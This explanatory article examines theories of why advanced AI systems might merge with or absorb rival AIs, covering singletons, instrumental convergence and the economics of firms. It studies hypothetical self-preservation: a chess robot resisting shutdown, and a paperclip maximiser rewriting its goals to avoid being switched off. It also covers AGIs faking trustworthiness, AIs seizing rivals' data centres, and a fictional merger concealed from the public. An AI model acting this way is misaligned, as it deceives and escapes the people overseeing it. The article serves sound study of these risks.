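# Why a superintelligence might merge with or absorb other AI systems

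## What does it mean for AI systems to merge?

In the theory of advanced AI, two or more AI systems merge when they agree to put their resources under one decision-maker that serves a compromise between their goals. Some theorists argue that capable AI systems with different goals would often gain by merging, and that a world with several of them might therefore end up with one. A superintelligence, meaning a system that far exceeds human cognitive performance in nearly all domains, might instead absorb its rivals, taking over their resources without their agreement and giving their goals little or no weight.

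Both claims concern hypothetical systems. Nobody knows of a present AI system that has merged its goals with another's in this sense. (Engineers also speak of "merging" two neural networks when they average the networks' parameters, the learned numbers inside them, which is a different operation.)

### Agents, goals and singletons

The argument starts from a simplified picture of an AI system as an agent, which chooses actions in pursuit of goals. Theorists usually represent an agent's goals as a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number. When the agent is uncertain what an action will lead to, it multiplies the number for each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adds up the products. The sum is the action's expected utility, and the agent takes the action with the highest one. Saying that the agent "wants" something is shorthand for this and implies nothing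 about feelings.

The computer engineer Wei Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, imagined two such agents, one whose only goal is to turn the universe into paperclips and another whose only goal is to turn it into staples. Both agents will seek steel, electricity and computers, though neither goal mentions them, because almost any plan for making paperclips or staples goes better with more of them. Getting steel is an instrumental goal, something an agent wants because it helps with nearly any further goal. The paperclip agent comes into conflict with the staple agent because both need the same steel, not because it objects to staples.

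Real systems fit this picture loosely. Nobody writes a utility function into a present-day language model. *Utility Engineering*, by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, uses utility functions to study how coherent the preferences of current AIs are, but it begins by noting that it remains unclear whether these systems have meaningful values. Two systems could also merge without a formula, by designing a successor whose values are a rougher compromise between their own. The formula is useful because it specifies the compromise exactly.

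Merging could end in what Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. The concept is deliberately broad, and includes a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligent machine that no other entity could threaten. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if there were independent space colonies within reach. A singleton could contain a great many independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does. Bostrom also allows for a singleton without a central institution. If all sufficiently advanced individuals came to hold fundamentally the same values, they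 and those values would together count as the agency.

In a multipolar world, by contrast, several AI systems or their owners hold independent power. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He cited the historical trend from hunter-gatherer bands through city-states to nation states and multinational organisations. But he called the question open, and a trend among human institutions is fairly weak evidence for a forecast about machines.

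### Five arrangements

Suppose the paperclip agent controls three quarters of the world's steel and computers, and the staple agent controls the rest. Suppose too that each values its product with diminishing returns, so the millionth paperclip adds less value than the first. Writers have described several ways such agents might combine, or stop short of combining, and "merge" sometimes covers more than one of them. These arrangements differ in what happens to the computers, the information, the goals and the original systems.

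Under a treaty, the agents trade and otherwise leave each other alone. The paperclip agent might exchange a better design for wire-drawing machines for a mine, and both might promise not to attack. Each keeps its own computers, except any it sells, and tells the other only what the deal requires. The weakness of this arrangement is that both agents keep running with their goals unchanged. The paperclip agent could still use every tonne of the staple agent's steel, so it will keep the treaty only as long as breaking it looks worse, and someone has to keep monitoring compliance.

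A joint successor replaces both original agents. Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, described it as a third AI that tries to maximise a weighted average of the two agents' utility functions, and to which they transfer all their information and physical assets. He says little about what happens to the originals, but an agent that has given away its computers has nothing left to run on, and in the usual account both shut down. The paperclip agent need not object, because its utility function counts paperclips and its own survival matters to it only as a means of getting them.

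The compromise can take an exact form. Write P for the number of paperclips and S for the number of staples, and let each agent's utility be the logarithm of its own product, a common way to express diminishing returns. The parties then settle their bargaining weights, a bargaining weight being the share of influence that one party's utility function has in the merged goal. With weights of ¾ and ¼, the successor maximises

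¾ log P + ¼ log S.

If a paperclip and a staple take the same amount of steel, the successor does best by putting three quarters of the steel into paperclips and a quarter into staples, because that is the only split at which the last tonne adds the same value in either use. The staple agent gets the share it began with, plus a share of whatever the two had been using to guard against each other. This split depends on the logarithm. If both agents had valued each item equally, however many they already had, the same weights would have led the successor to make only paperclips, and the staple agent would have had no reason to agree to the merger. Dai wanted the successor to combine beliefs as well as goals. In an aside for decision theorists, he specified a weighted combination of the two agents' priors, the probabilities each starts with.

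The agents could also rewrite themselves instead of building anything new. In mutual modification, each agent replaces its own utility function with the shared compromise, here ¾ log P + ¼ log S, and can keep its own steel, computers and memories. Two systems remain, though neither is a paperclip agent or a staple agent any longer, and they can pool what they know because neither gains by misleading the other. Whether they count as one decision-maker or two is partly a matter of definition; on Bostrom's broad use of "agency" they could be one. Dai thought this method should work just as well as a joint successor, provided that someone, such as a trusted third party, could enforce and verify the change. He also thought the process might stall once only two merged groups are left in the world, because there would be no third party to vouch for them.

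*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) illustrates how uneasy such a change could be with a thought experiment about an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with roughly the breadth of human ability. The AGI was a paperclip maximiser until it changed its own utility function. It cannot rule out that its earlier self left behind a mechanism that will one day restore the old goal. It briefly considers destroying itself to prevent this, but decides that the odds are too low to justify it. Later it belongs to a coalition of intelligent agents. Each member expects the others to find better means of betrayal as they get smarter, so each uses much of its new resources to look for changes to its own utility function that will make it look trustworthy, whether or not it is. Agents under that kind of pressure might converge on nearly the same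 utility function without a treaty, because they are competing for one another's trust.

One AI system can absorb another without its consent. The paperclip agent could break into the staple agent's data centres, or buy off their owner to get control of them, and run itself there. It would copy any useful information, such as the staple agent's maps of ore deposits, then delete the staple agent, freeze it or retrain it to want paperclips, and all the steel would go into paperclips. There is a continuous range of outcomes between this and an even-handed merger. For example, a contract that gives staples a bargaining weight of one in a thousand is formally a merger, but its result is very close to absorption. A staple agent might still accept that contract if it expected to lose a war.

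Running many instances of one model is a different kind of growth that involves only one of the two agents. An instance is one running copy of an AI model. Software is easy to copy, so the paperclip agent, or its owner, can run ten thousand instances if there are computers for them. The same parameters run on more machines, no goal changes, and the original becomes one instance among many. The staple agent is unaffected unless the extra computers come from it. *AGIs as collectives* argues that developers will have strong incentives to copy an AGI many times and connect the copies so they can share new knowledge, and that it may then be useful to think of the collective as one AGI. *What fully automated firms will look like* similarly predicts that a company of AI copies will resemble a single intelligence from the outside, because an idea that one copy has can spread to all of them intact.

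There is no compromise in this case, because there was only ever one goal. But identical copies will cooperate only if their goal is about the state of the world. Ten thousand agents that want there to be more paperclips are natural allies, but if each wants to be the one that has made the most paperclips, they are rivals from the moment of copying, even if their parameters are identical.

### How the idea developed

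Dai posted his proposal on 16 July 2008 to SL4, an email list about advanced AI and its consequences. He noted that two corporations can cooperate by either trading or merging, and suggested that AIs would prefer to merge, because they would have to check the new system only once, while building it. He concluded that any society of AIs might merge voluntarily into a singleton, which would then maximise a weighted average of all their utility functions. In his note, Bostrom had considered a technological lead, a convergence of values and growing political support as ways to a singleton. Dai added another way, a contract between AIs whose values still differ when they sign it.

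On 7 September, less than two months later, Dai described a gap in his own argument. Two rational agents would sometimes refuse to hand their assets to a successor that maximises the average, and his first example was the paperclip and staple agents. The proposal survived, but what the merged system should maximise has been an open question ever since.

Dai returned to merging in 2019, in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*. He now treated it as one example of a wider claim, that AIs will coordinate with each other more easily and on a larger scale than people can. If so, they would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves. This would undercut the economist Robin Hanson's suggestion that people could live safely beside far more capable machines as long as the same law protected both. Dai also saw a difficulty for AI safety, which was that a corrigible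 AI, one that allows authorised people to correct, change or shut it down, would seemingly be unable to merge with an AI that is not corrigible. He presented the wider claim as likely but did not demonstrate it, and he ended by asking readers whether they agreed.

More recently, the idea has appeared in narrative forecasts, which can show that an arrangement is coherent but not that it is likely. In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), an American and a Chinese superintelligence design a joint successor, Consensus-1, which replaces them both. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) uses the same name for a machine that three AIs build to enforce a treaty dividing outer space among them. All three keep their own goals, so the arrangement is a form of trade.

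### Consolidation by AIs and consolidation by owners

The paperclip agent bargains, rewrites itself or attacks because doing so will produce more paperclips. People who own or govern AI systems can also consolidate them, for profit or national security, even if the systems have no stake in it. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, another post from 2019, Dai found it plausible that some countries would nationalise all their productive resources and place them under one AGI, perhaps one that serves a supreme leader or a small group. Such an AGI would not need a utility function or any ambition to expand.

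*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) considers a milder case, in which two states, companies or individuals are deciding whether to build or buy a single AI to serve them both. If they cannot agree on what it should do, they may prefer to get one each. The mathematics resembles that of a joint successor, since a single policy has to satisfy two parties with different utility functions and beliefs. But here the parties are the AI's customers, and the AI contributes no goals of its own.

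When AI companies consolidate, the interests of owners and their AIs can diverge completely. In the story by the AI Futures Project, a company called NeuroMorph joins its larger rival, Elaris Labs. NeuroMorph's shareholders receive 40 per cent of the combined company and its chief executive becomes president, while the Elaris model becomes the only flagship. For the shareholders this is a merger on negotiated terms, but NeuroMorph's own model has no part in the negotiations, and the new company gives no weight to any goals the model may have. Later, the US president sells most of a third company's computing power to Elaris under the Defense Production Act, which in the story lets him compel private companies to pool resources. These events don't show whether the models would have chosen to combine.

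A peace agreement between governments can also conceal a merger between their AI systems. In the scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, two superintelligences propose and jointly design a successor whose goals are a compromise between their own. The public learns of it as part of a peace agreement between the two governments, and is told that it is meant to help both America and China flourish.

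## Why would an AI want what other AIs have?

Four months before Dai proposed merging, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro told a conference on AGI that even a chess-playing robot could be dangerous. In the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the robot's only goal is to play chess. It resists anyone who tries to switch it off, because it can't play chess while it is off. It improves its own software, because a better algorithm helps it in every later game. It guards its utility function, because a future version with a different goal would stop playing. It also gathers space, energy and matter, for the same reason that the paperclip agent seeks steel. Omohundro expected the robot to break into other machines and copy itself onto them, and in a world with several AIs, those machines may already be running another AI.

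Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, the paper behind the talk, called these tendencies drives. He meant that they will be present in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design unless something explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) put forward a general version, the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that agents with any of a wide range of final goals, the goals they have for their own sake, will pursue similar intermediate ones if they are intelligent enough. Bostrom paired it with the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. His list of convergent goals contains self-preservation, goal preservation, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources. Other AIs do not appear on it, so an argument for merging needs some further steps:

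1. A capable AI takes the actions that it expects to serve its goals best.
2. With nearly any goal, an agent can do more if it has more computing power, energy, materials and knowledge.
3. In a world with several capable AIs, the others hold much of what there is to get, and they can help or hinder the agent.
4. Combining with another AI, or taking it over, is sometimes the best way to deal with it.
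5. So a capable AI with nearly any goal will sometimes try to merge with other AIs or absorb them.

Omohundro and Bostrom make the claims about rationality and resources. The claim that combining with a rival is sometimes best needs a separate argument, because an AI can also ignore the rival, trade with it or disable it.

### Store, partner and threat

Suppose AI A controls 40 units of computing power and materials, and AI B controls 60. B's computers would run A's software as well as they run B's, and A could copy B's knowledge with less effort than rediscovering it. If B were only a store of useful things, A would do best to absorb it, provided that doing so took few resources. If A needs only one of those things, such as a better chip design, it can buy that instead.

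One AI, A, may gain more by working with another, B, than by deleting it. B may have skills that A would otherwise lose, or the two may be duplicating each other's research. They can get some of these gains through trade and more through a merger, because merging lets them pool what they know and stop monitoring each other.

B is also a threat because it competes for the same inputs and can exploit A's mistakes. Omohundro gave the example of an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. Another agent could keep charging it to travel in circles. A rival could also try to change A's goal, as when an arsonist persuades a book-loving agent to want to burn books. If B is dangerous enough, A might disable it by wrecking its data centres, but then A can't use them either. A merger removes the threat and keeps the hardware. If B is very small or very far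 away, contact may use more resources than A would gain, in which case A should ignore it.

Absorption looks like the best of these options for A if A can manage it, since A would get everything and give up nothing. Wu (2022), in the student dissertation *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, points out that even an AI with a large enough lead to break into a rival's system would need time to take full control of it. The rival might find a way to resist in that time, and resisting is usually easier than conquering. Wu relies mostly on historical analogy, for instance that the United States did not gain control of the world when it first had atomic bombs. That is weak evidence about software, which can act much faster than armies. Still, A can only count on absorbing B if its lead is wide and lasts long enough to use, and with 40 units against B's 60, A has no lead.

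One AI might not want to absorb another even if it could. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AIs to nation states, which can seek power without destroying every competitor because they may place some value on the welfare of people elsewhere.

### The price of a merger

Omohundro's theory also supplies the strongest objection to merging. If AIs protect their utility functions, A should refuse any contract that replaces its goal with a compromise. James Miller, Roman Yampolskiy and Olle Häggström explain why in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*. An AGI that is considering a switch from paperclips to thumbtacks still wants paperclips, so it judges each goal by how many paperclips would result. Keeping the old goal would probably lead to more. The AGI would seem to have the same reason to reject a switch to half paperclips and half thumbtacks.

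An AGI can serve its original goal better by accepting a merger that dilutes that goal, because the merger can also increase the resources available. Suppose A has 40 units of resources and B has 60, and that together they would produce 130 units' worth of output because they would no longer duplicate work or guard against each other. If 40 per cent of this goes to A's goal, that goal gets 52 units' worth, compared with 40 if A stays alone. B's goal gets 78 instead of 60.

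More generally, let V be the combined output and s the share that goes to A's goal. A gains if sV is more than 40, and B gains if (1 − s)V is more than 60. When V is 130, both gain from any split that gives A between about 31 and 54 per cent. When V is 100 or less, no split makes both better off.

The reply fails if A has a better option than standing alone. If ordinary trade with B would raise A's output to 55, A should trade and keep its goal intact. If A expects its holdings to double next year while B's stay the same, it should wait or demand a share that reflects its prospects. If A could absorb B safely, it could have all 130 for itself.

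A also has to believe that it will get the 52. If B might cheat and leave A's goal with nothing, A needs to be at least 77 per cent confident that the deal will hold, because 77 per cent of 52 is about 40.

The arithmetic of shares doesn't work for some goals. If B wants there to be no paperclips, it will use its 78 units to destroy what A makes with its 52. If A has a project that needs 60 units to succeed, 52 units are worth no more to it than 40. An agent could also value having an undiluted goal so highly, for its own sake, that extra paperclips would not compensate it.

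### Giving up a goal to survive

Omohundro allowed three exceptions to goal preservation. Two are unusual cases, in which the utility function refers to itself or is so large that storing it takes substantial resources. The third, which he credited to Carl Shulman, concerns conflict. An AI might add to its utility function a desire to take revenge even when doing so sets back its other goals, and show this to potential attackers to deter them.

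Miller and colleagues extended this exception from threats to promises and alliances. They argued that an AGI will usually have reason to change its utility function only if it expects the change to serve its old one, it cares how other agents, such as rivals or overseers, will treat it, and those agents can at least partly observe its utility function. An AGI that quickly became the most powerful agent in existence would not need to care how others treated it, so it would probably keep its goal.

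The paperclip maximiser in the story first dilutes its goal because it expects its programmers to switch it off. It could promise to look after their welfare, but it would have no reason to keep the promise once it was safe, and the programmers would probably realise this. So it rewrites its utility function to give equal weight to paperclips and to the programmers' desires. It calculates that this will lead to more paperclips than refusing to change. Later it gives equal weight to paperclips, the programmers' desires and the flourishing of humanity, because people left out of its goal would rightly fear it.

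A series of such changes can go wrong even if the agent agrees to every one. In another of their examples, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and both adopt a utility function that gives equal weight to each product. They then meet a powerful third AGI that loves thumbtacks and detests paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its goal. They agree because, by their shared utility function, the extra thumbtacks from working together outweigh the loss of every paperclip. The former paperclip maximiser now wants to rid the universe of paperclips. It could have prevented this by making its first change on the condition that it would never accept a later one that was worse by its original goal. But the thumbtack maximiser has a similar worry, that its partner's next change could easily remove the weight it now gives to thumbtacks.

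Dilution goes furthest in what they call a hyper-competitive environment, where many AGIs with the same technology compete for resources they need to survive and falling slightly behind is fatal. Every day each AGI meets another at random, and the two can reliably cooperate only if each can see from the other's utility function that it intends to. Let p be the fraction of an AGI's utility function devoted to influencing other agents. If a higher p always brings more resources, and AGIs with too few resources die, then p approaches one among the survivors. An AGI that started with paperclips as its only goal ends up giving them very little weight.

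This argument is informal, and it depends on resources continuing to rise with p and on the AGIs not coordinating to reduce competition, as they would by merging. Miller and colleagues accept that AGIs able to cooperate might agree to cap p well below one, though each would fear that the others were cheating. Their extreme case may therefore strengthen the argument for merging early, because an AI that refuses a 40 per cent share to keep its goal pure could lose nearly all of that goal to competition.

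### Goals that are modest or short-sighted

The numbers above are based on the assumption that A always has a use for more resources. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), described an AI whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. It has no use for a rival's computers, and acquiring them would delay the delivery.

An easily satisfied goal has a similar effect. If 30 units are enough for everything A wants, it gains nothing from having 52, though it may still have a reason to deal with B if it worries about losing the 30. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) gives a precise example with four possible outcomes. In the first position, an agent can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to one half,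 leaving the others at one sixth each. An "easy to please" agent, which is happy with every outcome but one, chooses the first position because it can then be certain of a good result, compared with a five in six chance in the second. A "hard to please" agent, which values only one outcome, chooses the second because its chance of getting that outcome is one half instead of one third. An easy-to-please AI would therefore mainly want protection from the worst that B could do, which a treaty might provide, while a hard-to-please AI has more reason to want B's resources.

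Short-sighted goals also weaken the argument. Suppose two actions each produce ten paperclips now, but one of them also changes the AI's goal from paperclips to cakes. An AI that counts only the paperclips from its next step has no reason to prefer either action, while one that counts paperclips over its whole life will avoid the change. The short-sighted AI wouldn't object to diluting its goal in a merger, but it would also have no reason to spend resources on a merger whose benefits come later.

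A reader offered that example in an online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a paper by Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler. Southan, Ward and Semler argue that instrumental rationality never requires an agent to preserve its goal, because an agent that has abandoned a goal isn't failing at anything it still wants. Another reader objected, using the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the desire after the first unless she presses a "goal preserve" button. The reader argued that if she decides not to press it, she is irrational at that moment, because she still wants a blue wall and is choosing an action that will prevent one.

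The objection seems right for an agent whose goal is that the wall be blue, which is the kind of agent a utility function over outcomes describes. If Southan, Ward and Semler are right about other kinds of agent, those agents could give up their goals without making a mistake, so dilution would no longer be a strong objection to merging. But we would also have less reason to expect them to hold out for a good share. One of the three accepted in the same discussion that an AI might preserve its goals for reasons other than instrumental rationality.

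### If the goal could be anything

A claim about nearly all goals can be true even if a few modest goals are exceptions. Gallow tested the general claim by asking what a rational superintelligence called Sia would probably do if her desires were drawn at random from all possible desires, with no bias towards any particular state of the world. In a single choice between two acts, she is as likely to prefer one as the other. If there are n acts, the probability that she chooses any given one is at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹. So if Sia were choosing whether to ignore, trade with, merge with, absorb or disable another AI, each option would have a probability of at least 1/16.

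Gallow did find that Sia is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, acts that allow her more choices later, and, in many decisions, acts that preserve her desires. To see why she tends to preserve them, suppose that she will soon choose between two prizes, and that she could first swap her desires for new ones that would make her choose the first prize. If she keeps her desires, she gets whichever prize she now prefers, whereas swapping them gets her one fixed result. When the value of each result is drawn at random from the same distribution, the better of two draws beats a third two times in three.

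Gallow found no general bias towards survival, cognitive enhancement or resources. Even the bias towards having more choices can favour a dangerous option. Suppose Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again each time she survives. She will tend to play, because more of her possible plans begin that way. In an online exchange about an earlier draft, Gallow said that two of the biases have opposite effects on seeking power. More plans begin with seeking power, which favours it, but those plans are less predictable, which counts against it. He did not know which bias would be stronger.

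Gallow also distinguished what is valuable to have from what is rational to pursue. A billion dollars would help him with his goals, but he isn't likely to go after it, because of the time it would take and the risk of failure. Likewise, B's computers may be useful to A but not worth the effort and risk of getting them. This is a good objection to predicting conquest or merger simply because resources are useful.

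Tarsney defends part of the original thesis. He measures an agent's power by the range of probability distributions over outcomes it can bring about. If one position gives an agent with random goals all the options of another and more, the agent is more likely to choose it. If the position expands the range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power expand the range in roughly this way, though he admits the claim involves a good deal of idealisation.

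Tarsney and Gallow reach different results partly because they count outcomes differently. Gallow allows Sia to care about how she gets her paperclips, so making them on captured computers and making them on her own computers are different outcomes, and she might dislike one of them. In Tarsney's model, both routes can lead to the same outcome. His model better fits an agent that sees B's computers simply as more computers, and for that agent the premise about resources mostly holds.

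The theory may not predict much, however. Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with random goals will choose. He expects power-seeking to be more predictable when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power. The theory may predict relatively little in a complex multipolar world, where seeking power is risky and rules out other things an agent may want. This weakens the case for merging, which starts in a multipolar world. The prediction would be firmer near the end of the process, when two AIs together control almost everything.

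Tarsney also leaves open when an agent that seeks power will try to take it from others. If several friends order a pizza and each would defer to any of the others, all of them have absolute power over the toppings. Agents have reason to fight over power when they want different things and won't defer to each other.

Work from 2026 has not settled the matter. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that an AI has an incentive to avoid human override whatever its goals. It derives the direction of this incentive from premises about persistence, so the argument does not depend on the distribution from which goals are drawn. But it concedes that the argument yields no prediction without knowing how strong the incentive is. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) sides with Gallow and holds that arguments about power-seeking may need more substantive assumptions, including technical ones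 about how the systems work.

Cappelen and colleagues note that Gallow's result assumes total ignorance about an AI's goals. Developers are rarely that ignorant, because they train systems for particular tasks, though training may not produce the goal they intended. Gallow concluded that people will have to find out empirically what desires future AIs are likely to have, if they have any. The most important question for merging is whether those desires are open-ended and long-term. An AI that wants to earn as much money as possible over many years has far more use for a rival's computers than one that wants to deliver a quart of milk.

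## Does one large system do better than several?

The example of A and B assumed that they held 100 units between them and could produce 130 by combining. Companies also have to choose between trading with each other and merging, so economists have studied where such gains come from and what uses them up.

### Why firms exist and why they stop growing

The economist Ronald Coase argued that firms exist because using a market is costly. A business could hire its staff and find an office again every day, but it would have to find the people, agree on prices and enforce the contracts each time. A firm avoids many of these transaction costs by giving people ongoing jobs. On this theory, as Dwarkesh Patel explains in *What fully automated firms will look like*, firms grow larger as organising work inside them becomes cheaper.

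Growth also adds costs. An employee may want to do less work, and a manager may want a bigger department than the company needs. The owner pays for inspections, bonuses and reports to monitor and motivate them, and still loses something to wasted effort. Economists call these agency costs. Roughly, a firm stops growing when taking on another activity would add more to its internal costs than it would save in transaction costs.

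Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore developed a theory of who should own the assets people work with. No contract can cover everything that might happen, and when something unforeseen happens, the owner of an asset decides what to do with it. This affects how much effort people make beforehand. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) give the example of a café manager who could learn what her neighbourhood likes to eat. If she owns the shop and the ovens, she can profit from that knowledge even if she falls out with the franchise company. If the company owns them, her knowledge is worth little without its cooperation, so she has less reason to acquire it. But a company that owns all the cafés has more reason to invest in making them work well together.

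### Dai's comparison of trading and merging

Dai used transaction costs and agency costs to argue that AIs would merge more readily than companies do. Two parties that trade have to bargain over each deal and enforce it, and they miss some good deals because each hides what it knows. These costs continue for as long as they trade. Two human companies can avoid some of them by merging, but the new company has more people to supervise, all with interests of their own. Its agency costs are therefore higher, and they are also permanent.

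A joint successor has no employees with goals of their own, so once the two AIs have checked it during construction, neither has anyone left to supervise. Suppose the AIs lose 3 units of resources a year to haggling, secrecy and monitoring when they trade, and thoroughly checking a successor takes 30 units. Merging would save that much in ten years. If they lose only a tenth of a unit a year, it would take three hundred years, and they may prefer to keep trading. So the argument for merging is strongest for patient AIs that trade with each other a lot.

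The argument also depends on one check being enough. If the successor's goal later changes as it learns, or if the check missed a flaw, the original AIs will no longer be there to correct it. Dai thought it much easier to inspect a new system during construction than to prove what code an existing AI is running, though he did not explain how to do either. He also counted no internal overhead for the successor once it was running. A successor in charge of half the world's factories would probably consist of many instances in different places, which would have to coordinate with each other.

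### Many copies with one loyalty

Dai's 2019 post, *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, reached a similar conclusion without relying on merged utility functions. Large companies can spread their fixed costs over more sales, and monopolies in different industries can merge and stop overcharging each other. Suppose steel costs $500 a tonne to make and a steel monopoly charges $800. A carmaker that could get $700 of value from another tonne won't buy it, so $200 of value is lost. If one company owns both businesses, it can transfer the steel internally at $500 and gain that $200.

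Human companies don't grow forever because the cost of coordinating people rises faster than the number of people. Dai attributed most of this cost to differences in what people want. If all the workers were copies of an AGI loyal to the chief executive, none would shirk or scheme for promotion, and they would be honest with each other. A shop can't rely on customers to say how much they would pay, because they would name a low figure, but two copies with the same goal could trust each other's answers. Looking only at efficiency, Dai saw no reason why copies of one AGI shouldn't control the whole economy.

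Bostrom had made much the same point in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage that a reader quoted in the discussion of *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*. The parts of an AI system could share the preferences of the whole, so the system could avoid many of the inefficiencies that limit human organisations. It would also be better at keeping secrets, because it would have no unhappy staff for a rival to bribe.

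In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Carl Shulman described how emulations could be made loyal to a group. An emulation is a program that imitates a particular human brain closely enough to do that person's work, and a superorganism is a group of emulations that act for the group, even when that means their own deletion. The builders of a superorganism could save one version of an emulation and test copies of it exhaustively, by putting them in staged situations and inspecting their software directly. Every later copy of that version would start with the same loyalties. Copies might diverge as they had different experiences, so members could agree to be deleted after a limited time. Shulman thought an economy of emulations might double in size within weeks, in which case a country that banned superorganisms could quickly fall behind one that allowed them.

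Dai expected superorganisms made of AGIs to grow larger than those made of emulated people. The best emulated lawyer and the best emulated engineer would probably be copies of different people, so an employer would have to choose between the best workers and workers who all want the same thing. Copies of an AGI could learn different trades and probably keep the same goal.

Patel uses Google to describe such a company in more detail. Copies of an AI chief executive replace Google's 30,000 middle managers, review every change to the code and handle every negotiation. A central model learns from everything the copies see, and the company might spend $100 billion a year on computing power for that model's decisions. Patel was only 25 per cent sure that this roughly describes how firms of AGIs will work.

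He also gave two reasons for caution. Following the writer Gwern Branwen, he argued that a company's internal plans need some outside measure of success, which profits and losses provide in a market. A company that grows too large may keep improving its plans by its own standards while losing touch with what customers want. Second, he noted in a footnote that agency costs could return at the top of the company, because the AI in charge would know everything about the business while the shareholders would know no more than they do today.

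*Your Left Brain Doesn’t Trade With Your Right* goes further than Patel and asks why AGIs would stay separate enough to trade at all. On this view, people need prices and contracts because they can't read each other's minds or copy each other's skills. An AI that had mastered contract law could pass the relevant parameters to another AI like a file.

Several readers doubted that it would be so easy. If each instance keeps learning on the job by changing its parameters, one instance's new parameters may no longer work in another. An AI that imports a skill from outside also has to check that the skill doesn't harm its interests. And even if every company used the same model, each would give it different instructions and confidential documents, which would make the instances specialists again. One reply was that most jobs involve little special context, because people become competent within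 six months to three years and spend part of that time learning general skills that an AGI would already have. This is plausible for skills, but companies would still have good reason not to share confidential information.

### Local knowledge and central control

In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could run an economy efficiently, because the necessary knowledge is scattered among millions of people and much of it is hard to put into words. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig used the theory of Grossman, Hart and Moore to model whether AI changes this.

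Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might each run a café. Everyone makes some effort that no contract can specify, and then they divide the proceeds by the Shapley value. Under this rule, each party's share is the average of what it adds when the parties join one at a time, taken over every possible order. The two managers can't produce anything jointly without headquarters. A manager's share therefore gives a weight of 1/2 to what she could produce alone, 1/6 to what she could produce with headquarters, and 1/3 to what all three could produce together.

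Two numbers determine who should own the cafés. The coordination multiplier, λ, measures how much more valuable a manager's extra effort becomes when headquarters directs both cafés together. Local autonomy, α, is the fraction of the value of that effort that she could get by running her own café without headquarters. Set the value of a little extra effort at 1 when she works with headquarters and one café. If headquarters owns both cafés, the part of her incentive that depends on ownership is λ/6. If she owns her café, it is 1/6 + α/2. Central ownership gives her the stronger incentive if

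λ > 1 + 3α.

Headquarters always has a stronger incentive when it owns the cafés, so central ownership is certain to be better overall if coordination makes a manager's effort sufficiently more valuable. If she could get a fifth of the value alone, coordination would have to make her effort more than 1.6 times as valuable. If she could get none of it alone, any gain from coordination would be enough.

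Hayek's argument corresponds to the case where only the manager can have the local knowledge and her café is useless without it. Headquarters then gains nothing from owning the second café when it works with only the first manager. Its incentives are the same whoever owns the cafés, but the managers make more effort if they own them, so local ownership is always better.

AI can change the result in two ways. It can turn local knowledge into data that headquarters can copy, for example by predicting from sales records what a shop's customers will buy. The formula above then applies again. AI can also let headquarters handle more at once. If there are N identical managers and headquarters can process information about only K of their cafés, central ownership is better whenever

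λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

With 100 cafés and α = 0.2, λ must exceed about 4.8 if headquarters can handle 25 cafés, but only about 1.2 if it can handle all 100.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig therefore predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers, and they find early signs of all three. In the 1980s Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system at its headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough and hand out free samples. In American retail, the share of the four largest firms has grown from under 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent. But these examples involve ordinary information technology, and retail changed in many other ways over those decades. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also warn that past trends may not predict the effects of much more powerful AI.

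The model is about people, who need a reason to make an effort. A copy that shares headquarters' goal would learn what the neighbourhood likes no matter who owned the ovens, so the main advantage of local ownership would disappear. This makes the case for one large firm of loyal copies stronger than the formulas imply. The model fits a merger between rivals less well, because the parties in it care only about their share of the proceeds, while the staple agent also cares what the combined business makes.

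Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect some decisions to remain local even if AIs make all of them. Radio signals take minutes to reach Mars, so a rover has to act by itself, and in share trading or combat a few milliseconds can matter. A local decision-maker may also do better in unusual cases with little data, and competition law may forbid an efficient merger. They think such exceptions will cover a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves. Delay is a weak objection to a single system with a single goal, because the rover can make its own decisions while pursuing the same goal as headquarters.

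### What shared goals leave unsolved

Robin Hanson rejected the idea that differing goals are the main obstacle to coordination. He told Dai that "even perfect value matching is consistent with quite poor coordination". Dai asked which other factors Hanson had in mind but got no answer, and said this left him somewhat uncertain about his own argument.

*Real-World Coordination Problems are Usually Information Problems* gives the example of a car dealership where the marketing department advertises particular cars and the salespeople are confused when customers call about them. This happens because the two departments sit apart and rarely talk, not because anyone is hiding anything.

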